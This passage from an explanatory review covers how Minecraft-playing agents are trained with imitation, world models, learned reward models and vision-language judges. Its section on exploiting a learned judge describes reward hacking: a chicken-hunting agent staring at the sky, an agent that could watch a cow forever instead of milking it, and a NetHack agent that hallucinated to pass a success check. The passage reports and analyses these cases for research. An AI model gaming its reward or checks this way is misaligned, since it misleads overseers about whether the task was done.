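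They trained a network on about 2,000 hours of these recordings to identify a player's action from the pictures before and after it. Identifying an action is much easier than choosing one, because the later pictures show its result. If the inventory opens in the next picture, for example, the player has probably just pressed the inventory key. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy, and further tests suggested that as little as 100 hours of recordings might have been enough.

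The researchers used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained another network to choose the same actions as the players, this time using only past frames. This stage used no reward, but the resulting agent could chop trees, make planks and occasionally make a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself.

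It did many of these things rarely. In an hour of play, it averaged 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. An agent that occasionally eats may also not learn to feed itself. Survival skills did not emerge in the item-collection experiment, where only materials earned a reward. Imitation can also exaggerate a habit. Agents often did nothing on more than 95% of steps, far more often than the people they were copying, until the researchers removed idle stretches from the recordings.

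Baker and colleagues next trained the agent in ten-minute episodes with a reward for progress towards a diamond pickaxe. Each type of wooden or stone item was worth a total of 1, coal and torches a total of 2 each, and each type of iron item a total of 4. Three diamonds were worth 8, as was a diamond pickaxe. The researchers also divided the reward for other items needed in quantity, so each of the first 20 planks earned 1/20. Otherwise the agent might have concentrated on planks and neglected the crafting table. The agent could earn rewards for any number of diamonds and diamond pickaxes, but only for a limited number of each other item.

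The researchers chose the quantities by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe, then added items a human player would find useful, such as torches and spare logs. The trained agent rarely collected the spare logs or placed the torches. The reward could also encourage poor choices. After the agent makes a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the reward for stone is to dig straight down, leaving the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table to make its next item, the stone pickaxe, so it would do better to spend a few seconds picking the table up first.

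The same reward produced very different results depending on what the network had learned beforehand:

| Training before the reward | Average reward | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost zero | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Imitation of the online videos | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, then imitation of early-game videos | 25 | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

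Paid players with the same goal obtained iron pickaxes in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15% and diamond pickaxes in 12%. Reward training took VPT past their average on the first two items, but it did much worse on the last. This doesn't show that VPT played Minecraft as well as a person in general. Kanitscheider and colleagues had argued a year earlier that an agent that only imitates people can't get far beyond the best recordings.

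Imitating early-game videos taught the agent no new behaviour but made it use its existing skills more often. Imitating people who were building houses led it to make 213 times as many crafting tables as before and to start making stone tools. But when the researchers trained both versions with a reward in preliminary tests, the early-game version overtook the house-building version after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. An agent's initial skills apparently don't fully predict what a reward can teach it. It may also have tendencies that are too weak to notice, such as using a furnace once it has ore and fuel.

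Reward training can easily erase such tendencies before they become useful. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. This penalty replaced the usual bonus for varied actions, so an agent with no reason to prefer one action would do what a person might do instead of something random. The penalty shrank after each round of training, to about 14% of its original strength after roughly 4,000 rounds, which gradually left the agent freer to pursue the reward. Without the penalty, the agent did not learn to obtain anything beyond the four items it could already make or collect at the start: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

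VPT learned a great deal from the reward, but only because it had already been trained by imitation. Before reward training, the early-game agent made roughly one crafting table every two hours. Afterwards, it usually made an iron pickaxe within ten minutes.

### Learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 and VPT both spent a long time playing Minecraft to learn from their rewards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, which doesn't play the game at all during training. It learns from 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI's paid players. These recordings contain the pictures, the players' actions and a log of events such as mining a diamond. The training has three stages:

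1. A world model learns to predict the video from earlier pictures and the player's actions.
2. The network learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a furnace. It also learns to predict the reward, which is based on whether the event log shows that the player completed the task.
3. The agent practises in the world model. The network's own reward predictions score this practice, since there is no real game running that could report success.

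The last stage works only if the predicted game behaves like the real one. Hafner and colleagues tested this by having a person play inside the world model with a mouse and keyboard. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the predicted inventory sometimes become unclear or change.

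The world model learned mostly from the video. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, picture accuracy by one measure still improved 85% as much as when they supplied all the actions. They also trained the predictions on ordinary play and left out the extra successful clips they used for imitation, since those clips might have made the model predict success too often.

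The researchers tested each agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. Gemma 3 is a Google model that already had general training on text and images.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | The same, after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
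| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

These figures separate the effect of the reward from the effect of learning to predict the game. Learning to predict the game raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, and reward training raised it to 29.0%. The reward made almost no difference to stone pickaxes, which the agent could already make, but it made more difference to later items. Reward training also cut the average time successful agents needed to make an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is less certain, because 0.7% is only seven episodes.

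Dreamer 4 learned how to do each task from the recordings and its practice, but it didn't have to discover the order of the technology tree. During the tests, a list written by people gave it the tasks in order, starting with 10 logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. A version of the imitating agent that started from the world model but received no task instructions made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. Adding the instructions raised this to 16.9%, a larger gain than reward training produced.

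The three diamond-finding agents had very different sources of experience:

| | DreamerV3 | VPT with reward training | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used in training | None | About 2,000 recorded hours and 70,000 hours of online video | 2,541 recorded hours |
| The agent's own play | 1,400 hours | 194,000 hours | None |
| Controls | 25 simplified actions | Mouse and keyboard | Mouse and keyboard |
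| Length of an episode | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | Almost 20% | 0.7% |

VPT is by far the most reliable of the three, even though it has the shortest episodes and can't use simplified controls. It also practised about 140 times as long as DreamerV3. Human recordings can help an agent find its first rewards, but becoming reliable at a long task still seems to take a lot of practice with the reward, at least for agents like these.

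### Agents that already knew about Minecraft

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes agents that completed a much longer task without any reward training in the game. The researchers placed four agents in a new, randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon by any means allowed in Survival mode. Each agent was a copy of a general-purpose coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The researchers did not assign roles or provide a strategy.

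The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then it had written 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and its players had died 605 times. The game logged the advancement for killing the dragon, which confirmed the victory, but nobody used this signal to train the agents.

The agents played Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs and running them through Mineflayer, a software library for controlling the game's characters. They did not see the screen or press keys. A program could, for example, make a character walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent then read a text report of what had happened and wrote the next program.

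Mineflayer provides several skills that the other agents had to learn. It can break a block with one command, and an add-on plans the route to it. It also reports blocks hidden behind solid rock, which makes finding diamonds far easier than for a human player or Dreamer 4. The library doesn't specify which items to collect or in what order, so the agents using it had to work that out.

Much of this knowledge came from the model's earlier training, which had taught it a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer. The agents had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether within two hours. To collect ender pearls, they built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. The Endermen that drop the pearls are almost three blocks tall, so the agents could attract them without letting them in. To find the stronghold, one agent threw Eyes of Ender from two places and calculated that their paths would cross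 at a point which turned out to be 43 metres from the portal room.

The agents also learned during the run by keeping notes and reusing code. After 19 minutes, one of them discovered a problem with Mineflayer's crafting command and warned the others. All four agents later used a short workaround, which appeared in 655 of their programs. DreamerV3 would have needed many attempts to learn from such a mistake by adjusting its networks, while these agents could correct it by sharing a few lines of code.

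The agents' knowledge didn't always help when they needed it. They opened the portal to the End after about 13 hours, but none of them pointed out until about 21 hours into the run that crystals on top of the pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. This is standard advice for human players and was probably in the model's training data. The team then destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes after the last one.

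Without a fixed penalty for dying, the agents could judge each death by its consequences. One agent set the team back when it burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder, an ingredient of the Eyes of Ender. But when the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void, because emptying the End would reset it. They reappeared in the ordinary world and could return. An agent trained with the LessWrong team's penalty of 300 for each death would have had a strong reason not to jump.

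The run has several limits. The researchers used Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. They also report only one run, so nobody knows how often the same team would succeed. Faldor and colleagues mention two community projects that had also recently killed the dragon with language models. One of them used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty, with 37 ready-made tools for playing the game.

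The dragon's death came after the equivalent of nearly two million game steps, so as the only training reward it would have helped an agent starting from nothing even less than a diamond would. The Gemini agents could pursue it because they understood the instruction and could work out the intermediate steps themselves, but they still depended on software to see and move for them. Claude Opus 5.5 also depended on automated tools in the LiveCraft tests and did far worse without them. General knowledge can replace much of what a reward would otherwise have to teach an agent about what to do in Minecraft, but current models still have trouble doing it through the game's ordinary controls.

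## Rewards learned from human judgement, video and language

A program can easily check whether the Ender Dragon is dead. It is much harder to check whether an agent has followed an instruction to build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then find a good spot and take a scenic picture of it. Code could detect flowing water, but someone would still have to define "beautiful" and "scenic". Most people can recognise both qualities without being able to write down the rule they use.

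When nobody can write a success check, a designer can try to learn the reward rule from examples of people's judgement. The result is a reward model, a trained network that scores behaviour. Its training data can come from people who compare recordings of agents, from narrated videos of the game, or from another AI model that makes the comparisons instead of people.

### Four tasks without a reward function

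The waterfall task comes from BASALT, a Minecraft competition that ran in 2021 and 2022. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, chose four tasks for which they expected reward functions to be hard to write. Entrants got a short description of each in English and recordings of people doing it. In 2022 the tasks were:

- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
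- Build a waterfall and take a picture of it within five minutes.
- Build a pen next to a village house within five minutes and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- Build a house in the style of the village within twelve minutes, again without harming the village, and then turn around slowly to show it.

Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent sees when it ends the episode. Agents ended the episode by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022.

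Entrants could use any method, including a hand-written reward function, but their programs could not read extra data from the game. People judged the results because, as Shah explains in a summary of the project, a program that could score the agents automatically could also serve as their reward function, and the task would then no longer be hard to specify.

A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turned these choices into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and raises the estimate more for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. The organisers rescaled the ratings so that the average on each task was 0, then averaged each agent's ratings over the four tasks. A score therefore only shows how an agent compares with others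 in the same competition.

### What won, and how far it was from human play

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. The top three were KAIROS (0.67), obsidian (0.61) and NotYourRL (0.55). The organisers' baseline, a network that imitated the recordings, scored −0.21. Judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw, and Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, think the top three might have finished in a different order if the judging had been repeated.

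KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its other three scores were close to zero. The team wrote a script of stages for each task and trained a network on about 82,000 labelled pictures to recognise features such as caves, animals and water. When the network was confident that the agent was in a cave, the script made the agent throw the snowball. Obsidian relied on imitation and used a network with memory, which helped its agent stay near the finished waterfall instead of wandering off. Even on the cave task, which the organisers had meant to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded much less often than people.

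In 2022 entrants could start from VPT, so their agents were already able to move around. The organisers also had two expert players do the tasks. The table gives some of the scores.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
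| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp beat the baseline by a smaller margin than it lost to the weaker of the two people. Like KAIROS the year before, it combined trained networks with scripts. It used a version of VPT for walking, networks that detected caves, animals and flat ground, and fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the person did next. Voggite improved the imitation baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as emptying the bucket.

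None of the top three agents in either year learned from people's comparisons, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of human feedback during retraining. Two teams tried to build reward models from comparisons in 2022. KAIROS combined its reward model with imitation, and KABasalt spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing reward-learning software. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* reports that both teams won research prizes but scored slightly below the baseline. These results are weak evidence against reward models in general, because the teams had little time and feedback. Hand-written scripts were still the easier way to win, even though the contest was meant to encourage learning from people.

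### What the judges noticed

In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues published the material from the 2022 competition so that others could train and test agents on the same tasks. It contains 361 hours of human play in nearly 14,000 videos, and 3,049 comparisons between 17 players, including the two experts. For each comparison, the judge also explained the choice in writing and answered further questions, such as which player seemed more human or chose the better location.

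The extra answers make it possible to see problems that a single score would obscure. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as the human experts did, but it did worse on every other question about that task, including those on location and photograph quality. A success check for flowing water would not have detected these weaknesses. On the cave task, the agent searched in sensible places but had trouble finding a cave, so Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was at fault.

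Milani and colleagues also looked for simple measurements that could indicate progress during training. People clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times while building a house and between 20 and 40 times for a waterfall or a pen. An agent that never clicks is probably not building anything. But they warn against using such counts as a reward, because an agent could easily exploit them, for example by clicking repeatedly without building anything that looks like a house.

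### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to give each a consistent mark out of ten. To learn from these choices, a reward model gives every step of a clip a number, and R(A) is the sum of those numbers over clip A. The model then predicts the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

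The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons.

Suppose the network gives a waterfall clip a total reward of 2.0 and a clip of an agent stuck in a ditch 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the network predicts that a person will choose the waterfall with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses the waterfall, the penalty is 0.20, and training moves the two totals slightly further apart. If the person chooses the ditch, the penalty is 1.70, and training pushes the totals towards each other about four and a half times as hard. After many comparisons, the network's rewards predict most choices well,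 and an agent can train on them.

Because the formula uses only the difference between the two totals, the comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would not change any prediction about clips of equal length. But in BASALT the agent decides when to end the episode by pressing the Escape key. An extra 1 per step would reward it for delaying as long as possible, while 1 less per step might lead it to press the key immediately. The designer has to address this separately, for example by fixing the episode's length during training.

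A reward model can also predict choices well without helping the agent improve. NotYourRL was short of time in 2021, so it generated its comparisons automatically. It always ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random actions, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these choices correctly on all four tasks, but training on it produced no visible improvement, so the team entered an agent that had only learned by imitation. Shah and colleagues suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but didn't contain enough information about the task. A network could get most of the comparisons right by recognising how a person moves the mouse, without learning to recognise a waterfall.

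Real human choices would be more informative, but they take a lot of work to collect. The 3,049 comparisons in BEDD took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, though the judges also had to answer the extra questions. This is one reason researchers have looked for existing judgements, or for a program that can make them.

### MineCLIP: learning from what players say

People have posted years of Minecraft videos in which they talk about what they are doing. When a player says "now I'm going to shear this sheep", there is usually a sheep nearby. Fan and colleagues used this link between speech and gameplay to train MineCLIP, the learned reward that accompanies MineDojo's programmatic tasks, on 640,000 16-second clips, each paired with the words spoken during it.

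MineCLIP contains one network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a 16-frame video clip. Training makes the two lists similar when the sentence and clip belong together and dissimilar when they don't. The trained networks can then compare any instruction with any clip, even if the instruction wasn't used in training.

While an agent is learning, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames, less than a second of play, with the instruction and with a set of other sentences. It calculates the probability P that the instruction is the best match, and the agent receives

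reward = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where N is the number of sentences. With 32 sentences, a random guess would give each a probability of about 0.03. A clip that matches the instruction with P = 0.40 earns 0.37, and a clip that matches no better than chance earns nothing.

Fan and colleagues compared this with the hand-written rewards for approaching and hitting the right creature. In both cases the agent also got a reward for success. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

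| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Fight an Enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 |

MineCLIP averages 37%, compared with 45% for the hand-written rewards. The researchers call MineCLIP competitive because the overall difference is not statistically significant, but with only eight tasks and large variation between runs, such a test could easily miss a real difference. MineCLIP's main advantage is that it needs only a sentence for each new task and works from the screen image, while the hand-written rewards use hidden data such as the exact distance to the animal.

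MineCLIP can also provide a reward where no success check exists. Agents trained only on its reward learned to dig holes and lay carpets, with success rates above 90%, and found an ocean in 33% of episodes. But Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to measure success. To justify this, they had people select 100 successes and 100 failures for each of the four tasks, and MineCLIP's labels matched the human ones almost perfectly. This is good evidence that MineCLIP can recognise an ocean, but weaker evidence that its labels are reliable for agents trained to maximise its score.

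### A cow in view is worth the same near or far

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the named creature is visible. MineCLIP is trained to match players' words with what is on the screen, and players talk about a cow whether it is two blocks away or twenty, so the training does little to teach it the difference. But an agent that has to reach the cow needs to know when it is getting closer.

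That matters most for hunting, because the animal runs away after the first hit and the agent has to chase it. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded at milking cows in 84% of episodes but at hunting them in only 12%. The agent meant to hunt a chicken never succeeded and kept looking at the sky, apparently because this earned a high reward. Jiang and colleagues blame videos whose narration doesn't match the picture.

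They made two changes. They selected clips in which the words and the picture matched more closely, and they estimated how large the named object appeared in each training clip. When it was small, they sometimes deliberately labelled a matching clip and sentence as a mismatch, more often for smaller objects, up to half the time. The network learned to give lower scores to distant animals, so the agent's reward now rose as it approached one. The table gives success rates in per cent.

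| Task | MineCLIP | Better clips | Better clips and object size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that MineCLIP's reward only partly tracks the true distance to a visible target. The rank correlations were between −0.37 and −0.59, where −1 would mean that the reward always rose as the target got closer. A reward focused on the target object tracked distance more closely and worked better for milking and shearing, but not for chopping trees.

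The success rates for MineCLIP also vary widely between studies. For hunting a cow, Fan and colleagues report 83.5%, Jiang and colleagues 11.6%, and a third group 9%. Fan and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate its own highest-scoring attempts, a step that the third group left out. How well a learned reward seems to work can depend heavily on the rest of the training.

### Letting an AI model do the comparing

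Vision-language models can compare two screenshots and pick the one closer to a goal, so they can replace the human judge in the preference formula. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for this. For every 1,000 steps the agent played, the researchers drew 50 pairs of screenshots from its experience and had the model pick the one in each pair that better achieved a goal such as "milk a cow". A million steps would need 50,000 comparisons, which would take people about 4,500 hours if each took as long as a BEDD comparison.

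The answers train two networks. The first gives each picture a value, using the preference formula with single pictures in place of clips. The second estimates the probability that one of two pictures is better. During play, it compares the current picture with the one from 16 steps earlier. The score is 1 for progress, −1 for moving backwards, and 0 if the estimate is uncertain or if swapping the pictures changes which one is rated better. The final reward is the average of this score and the first network's value.

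The second network helps with tasks where no fixed value for each state can be right. In one small test, an agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. The value of its position can't keep rising all the way round, because the agent ends up where it started. An agent with only the first network failed, while one that got rewards for progress between positions learned the task. Progress judgements also stayed more consistent during training, whereas the first network's values for the same recording changed considerably between steps 512,000 and 942,000.

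Chen and colleagues tested the method on four MineDojo tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent. RL-VLM-F is an earlier method that learns only a value for each picture.

| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, with intermediate rewards | 99 | 38 | 67 | 58 |
| Success only | 84 | 37 | 47 | 15 |
| MineCLIP | 11 | 31 | 20 | 9 |
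| RL-VLM-F | 53 | 50 | 47 | 29 |
| VLM-AR3L | 85 | 95 | 70 | 52 |

VLM-AR3L beat both other learned rewards on every task. Compared with the hand-written reward, it was much better at milking, clearly worse at fighting and about equal on the other two tasks. The tests were small, with three training runs and five test episodes for each run's best version. The 95% can't be an average of 15 successes and failures, so the researchers must have calculated it another way. The agent had 500 steps and always played in the same world, on flat grassland with the target nearby, which made the tasks easy to begin.

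The labels were still good enough to learn from. On 100 test pairs per task, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time, compared with 39% to 56% for MineCLIP and 50% for guessing. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm because the reward networks learn what most of the labels have in common. In tests with a smaller labelling model, Phi-3.5, training a network on the labels worked better than querying the model at every step.

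More accurate labels did not always produce a better agent, however. Phi-3.5 labelled 90% of the milking and shearing pairs correctly, more than Gemini did, but the agents trained on its labels succeeded less often (81% against 95% for milking, and 53% against 70% for shearing). The results varied a lot between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Alternatively, a few mistakes in important situations may matter more than the overall error rate.

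### Automatic marks for open tasks

The same kind of model can mark whole attempts. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,452 Minecraft tasks, many of which, such as decorating a cave, have no clear success signal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first writes marking criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognising errors and creativity. It then uses every 30th frame of a video of the attempt to give a mark under each heading, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

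To test whether the marks agree with people's, the researchers had 20 experienced players judge attempts by agents and humans on 60 tasks. In 236 pairs, the players preferred one attempt to the other. The table gives F1 scores for how well three automatic methods predicted which attempt had made more progress. A score of 100 means complete agreement.

| Method | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
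|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o without written criteria | 100 | 73 | 53 | 49 | 100 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

Zheng and colleagues advertise 91.5% agreement, but that is the average over all six headings, and the figure for task progress alone is 84.0%. Both figures leave out pairs that the players called a tie or thought equally bad, which are the hardest to judge. This is a serious omission for tasks like BASALT's, where judges often could not choose.

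MineCLIP did far worse here than in Fan and colleagues' own test, but the two results are compatible. Their test involved telling an ocean from dry land, which is easier than deciding which of two attempts at a craft recipe got further.

GPT-4o's marks for progress on single attempts had a correlation of 0.78 with the players' marks, compared with 0.83 between two human markers. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69. So GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, and creativity was harder to mark consistently.

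Zheng and colleagues then scored four existing agents. On a task to build a waterfall, their average progress scores were between 0.05 and 0.25. The highest-scoring agent, the version of VPT trained with rewards for obtaining diamonds, still rarely got far.

### Exploiting a learned judge

A learned reward is still only a proxy for what the designer wants, so it is also open to reward hacking. The clearest example is the chicken-hunting agent that watched the sky. A designer can spot a faulty line in reward code, such as the code that Auto MC-Reward's language model writes, but nobody can find a fault by reading MineCLIP's 150 million parameters. Jiang and colleagues discovered the fault in the chicken-hunting reward by watching the agent.

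Rewarding a view of the target can also discourage an agent from finishing the task. Suppose a cow in view earns 0.1 per step, and milking it earns 1 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, watching the cow forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the agent earns more by never milking it. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) limits this problem by giving MineCLIP's reward only when the score reaches a new high for the episode, so an agent can't keep earning by staring. But each reward depends on the score itself rather than the increase, so an agent that approaches slowly and reaches many slightly higher scores earns more than one that walks straight to the target. This shouldn't matter much, because the reward for obtaining the item is much larger.

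VLM-AR3L's progress reward has the same weakness as Auto MC-Reward's reward for approaching a tree: an agent could accumulate reward by repeatedly approaching a cow slowly and backing away quickly. Chen and colleagues do not report any agent exploiting this, and a 500-step episode allows only a few repetitions. Potential-based shaping would prevent the exploit, but it also can't reward an agent for going round a ring.

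*Motif* (2023) describes a reward model for NetHack, trained on a language model's preferences about what looks like progress in the game. Agents trained on this reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and stayed alive longer. The researchers then added the reward for a task called Oracle, in which the agent has to go deep into the dungeon and stand next to a character of that name. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, where earlier methods had often failed altogether.

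The agent had found a way to hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees creatures as random other creatures, and eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it counted this as a success. The fault was in this hand-written check, not in the learned reward. But the learned reward probably helped the agent explore well enough to find the fault, and neither reward alone would have made the problem obvious.

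One reply to the objection is to keep training the judge. VLM-AR3L continually collects new comparisons from the agent's own play, so if the agent starts staring at the sky, the comparisons will soon include pictures of the sky. A judge trained once on old videos, like MineCLIP, is not updated this way. KAIROS used the same idea in 2022, asking people to compare videos that its agent had produced during training. But new comparisons can correct the reward model only if whoever makes them notices the problem. A vision-language model that mistakes one animal for another will repeat the mistake in every new batch, and two still pictures may not show how the agent reached its position.

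Shah and colleagues offer a more fundamental reply in their competition proposal. They argue that the trouble comes from treating a reward function as the final definition of good behaviour in every situation, when it is only evidence of what the designer wants. On this view, comparisons, recordings and written instructions are further evidence, and a system should be able to revise its goal as more comes in. The argument is reasonable, but most of the systems described here instead turn the evidence into a single number and train an agent to raise it as far as possible.

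A more practical precaution is to evaluate the agent with something other than its training reward. Chen and colleagues counted successes with the game's own data, and BASALT used people. When MineCLIP both rewards an agent for laying carpet and decides whether it has done so, the evaluation would miss any error that the reward shares. MCU could develop the same problem, since its software lets researchers use GPT-4o's scores as a training reward. An agent trained that way would need a different evaluator. GPT-4o's high agreement with human players would no longer be reassuring, because it was measured on agents that were not trained to raise GPT-4o's scores.

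Human judgement is also imperfect, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that judges may overlook things the organisers care about or give too much weight to things that don't matter. They accepted this for the competition and told entrants to aim for what the judges would prefer. For the waterfall task, this is close to the real goal, because a picture is scenic if people find it scenic. It works less well for the instruction not to harm the village, because an agent could do damage that the video doesn't show.

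## Goals taken from recorded play or chosen by the agent

BASALT's organisers chose the task of building a waterfall, and its judges decided how well an agent had done it. An agent can instead get its goals from recordings of people playing, look for whatever it has not seen before, or let a language model pick its next task. People then don't have to specify every task, but the recordings, the search for novelty or the language model still determines what the agent learns to do.

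### Turning a failed attempt into a success

A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal along with the current picture, and acts to reach it. If training rewards only success, someone has to supply goals that the agent sometimes reaches. Hindsight relabelling, which a 2017 method called Hindsight Experience Replay made popular, avoids this by choosing the goal afterwards:

1. Record a person or an agent playing.
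2. Pick a moment in the recording.
3. Treat the state of the game at that moment as the goal of all the steps before it.
4. Train the policy on those steps as an example of how to reach that goal.

Suppose an agent has 200 steps to build a wall five blocks long and two blocks high. It walks to open ground and has placed three blocks in a row by step 100. Then it wanders off and is standing by a pond when time runs out.

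| Goal | Steps used | Reward | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full wall | 1–200 | 0 throughout | Almost nothing |
| The scene at step 100 | 1–100 | 1 at step 100 | How to place three blocks in a row |
| The scene at step 200 | 1–200 | 1 at step 200 | How to get to the pond |

A recording is still accurate after its goal is changed. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that the goal doesn't affect how the game responds to an action. Three blocks placed in a row would have ended up in the same position whatever the agent was trying to build.

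The pond example is partly misleading, because placing three blocks had nothing to do with reaching the pond. This matters less with many recordings, since most walks to a pond don't include any building. A problem that is harder to fix is that relabelling this attempt can't produce an example of the full wall. The agent has to work out how to build one from shorter rows, or build a longer row by chance and learn from that.

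Training only on relabelled successes can also teach an agent to take bad risks. Suppose that out of 100 players, 80 try to jump across a lava pool and half of them die, while the other 20 walk around it safely. The successful examples of reaching the far side are then 40 jumps and 20 walks, so an agent that copies them will usually jump.

An agent can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of reaching the goal after each action, which is 50% for jumping and 100% for walking. But to learn those figures, it also needs the recordings of players who died trying to cross.

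### STEVE-1: copying players on request

OpenAI's VPT learned to imitate people from online video, but it didn't take instructions. In *STEVE-1* (2023), Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues used hindsight relabelling to turn VPT into an agent that follows instructions. They collected 54 million frames of play, about a month of continuous play, with the matching key presses and mouse movements. Nearly three quarters came from OpenAI's paid players, and the rest came from VPT agents playing on their own. The researchers made the agents' play more varied by randomly switching agents, clearing their memory and turning them to face new directions.

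A program picked random moments in each recording and gave every step the next chosen moment as its goal, so the policy also practised changing goals partway through. Each goal was the list of numbers that MineCLIP, a network that matches Minecraft clips with sentences, produces from the 16 frames ending at that moment. The policy learned to predict the player's actions from the frames and the goal. This training used no reward and cost only $60 in computing.

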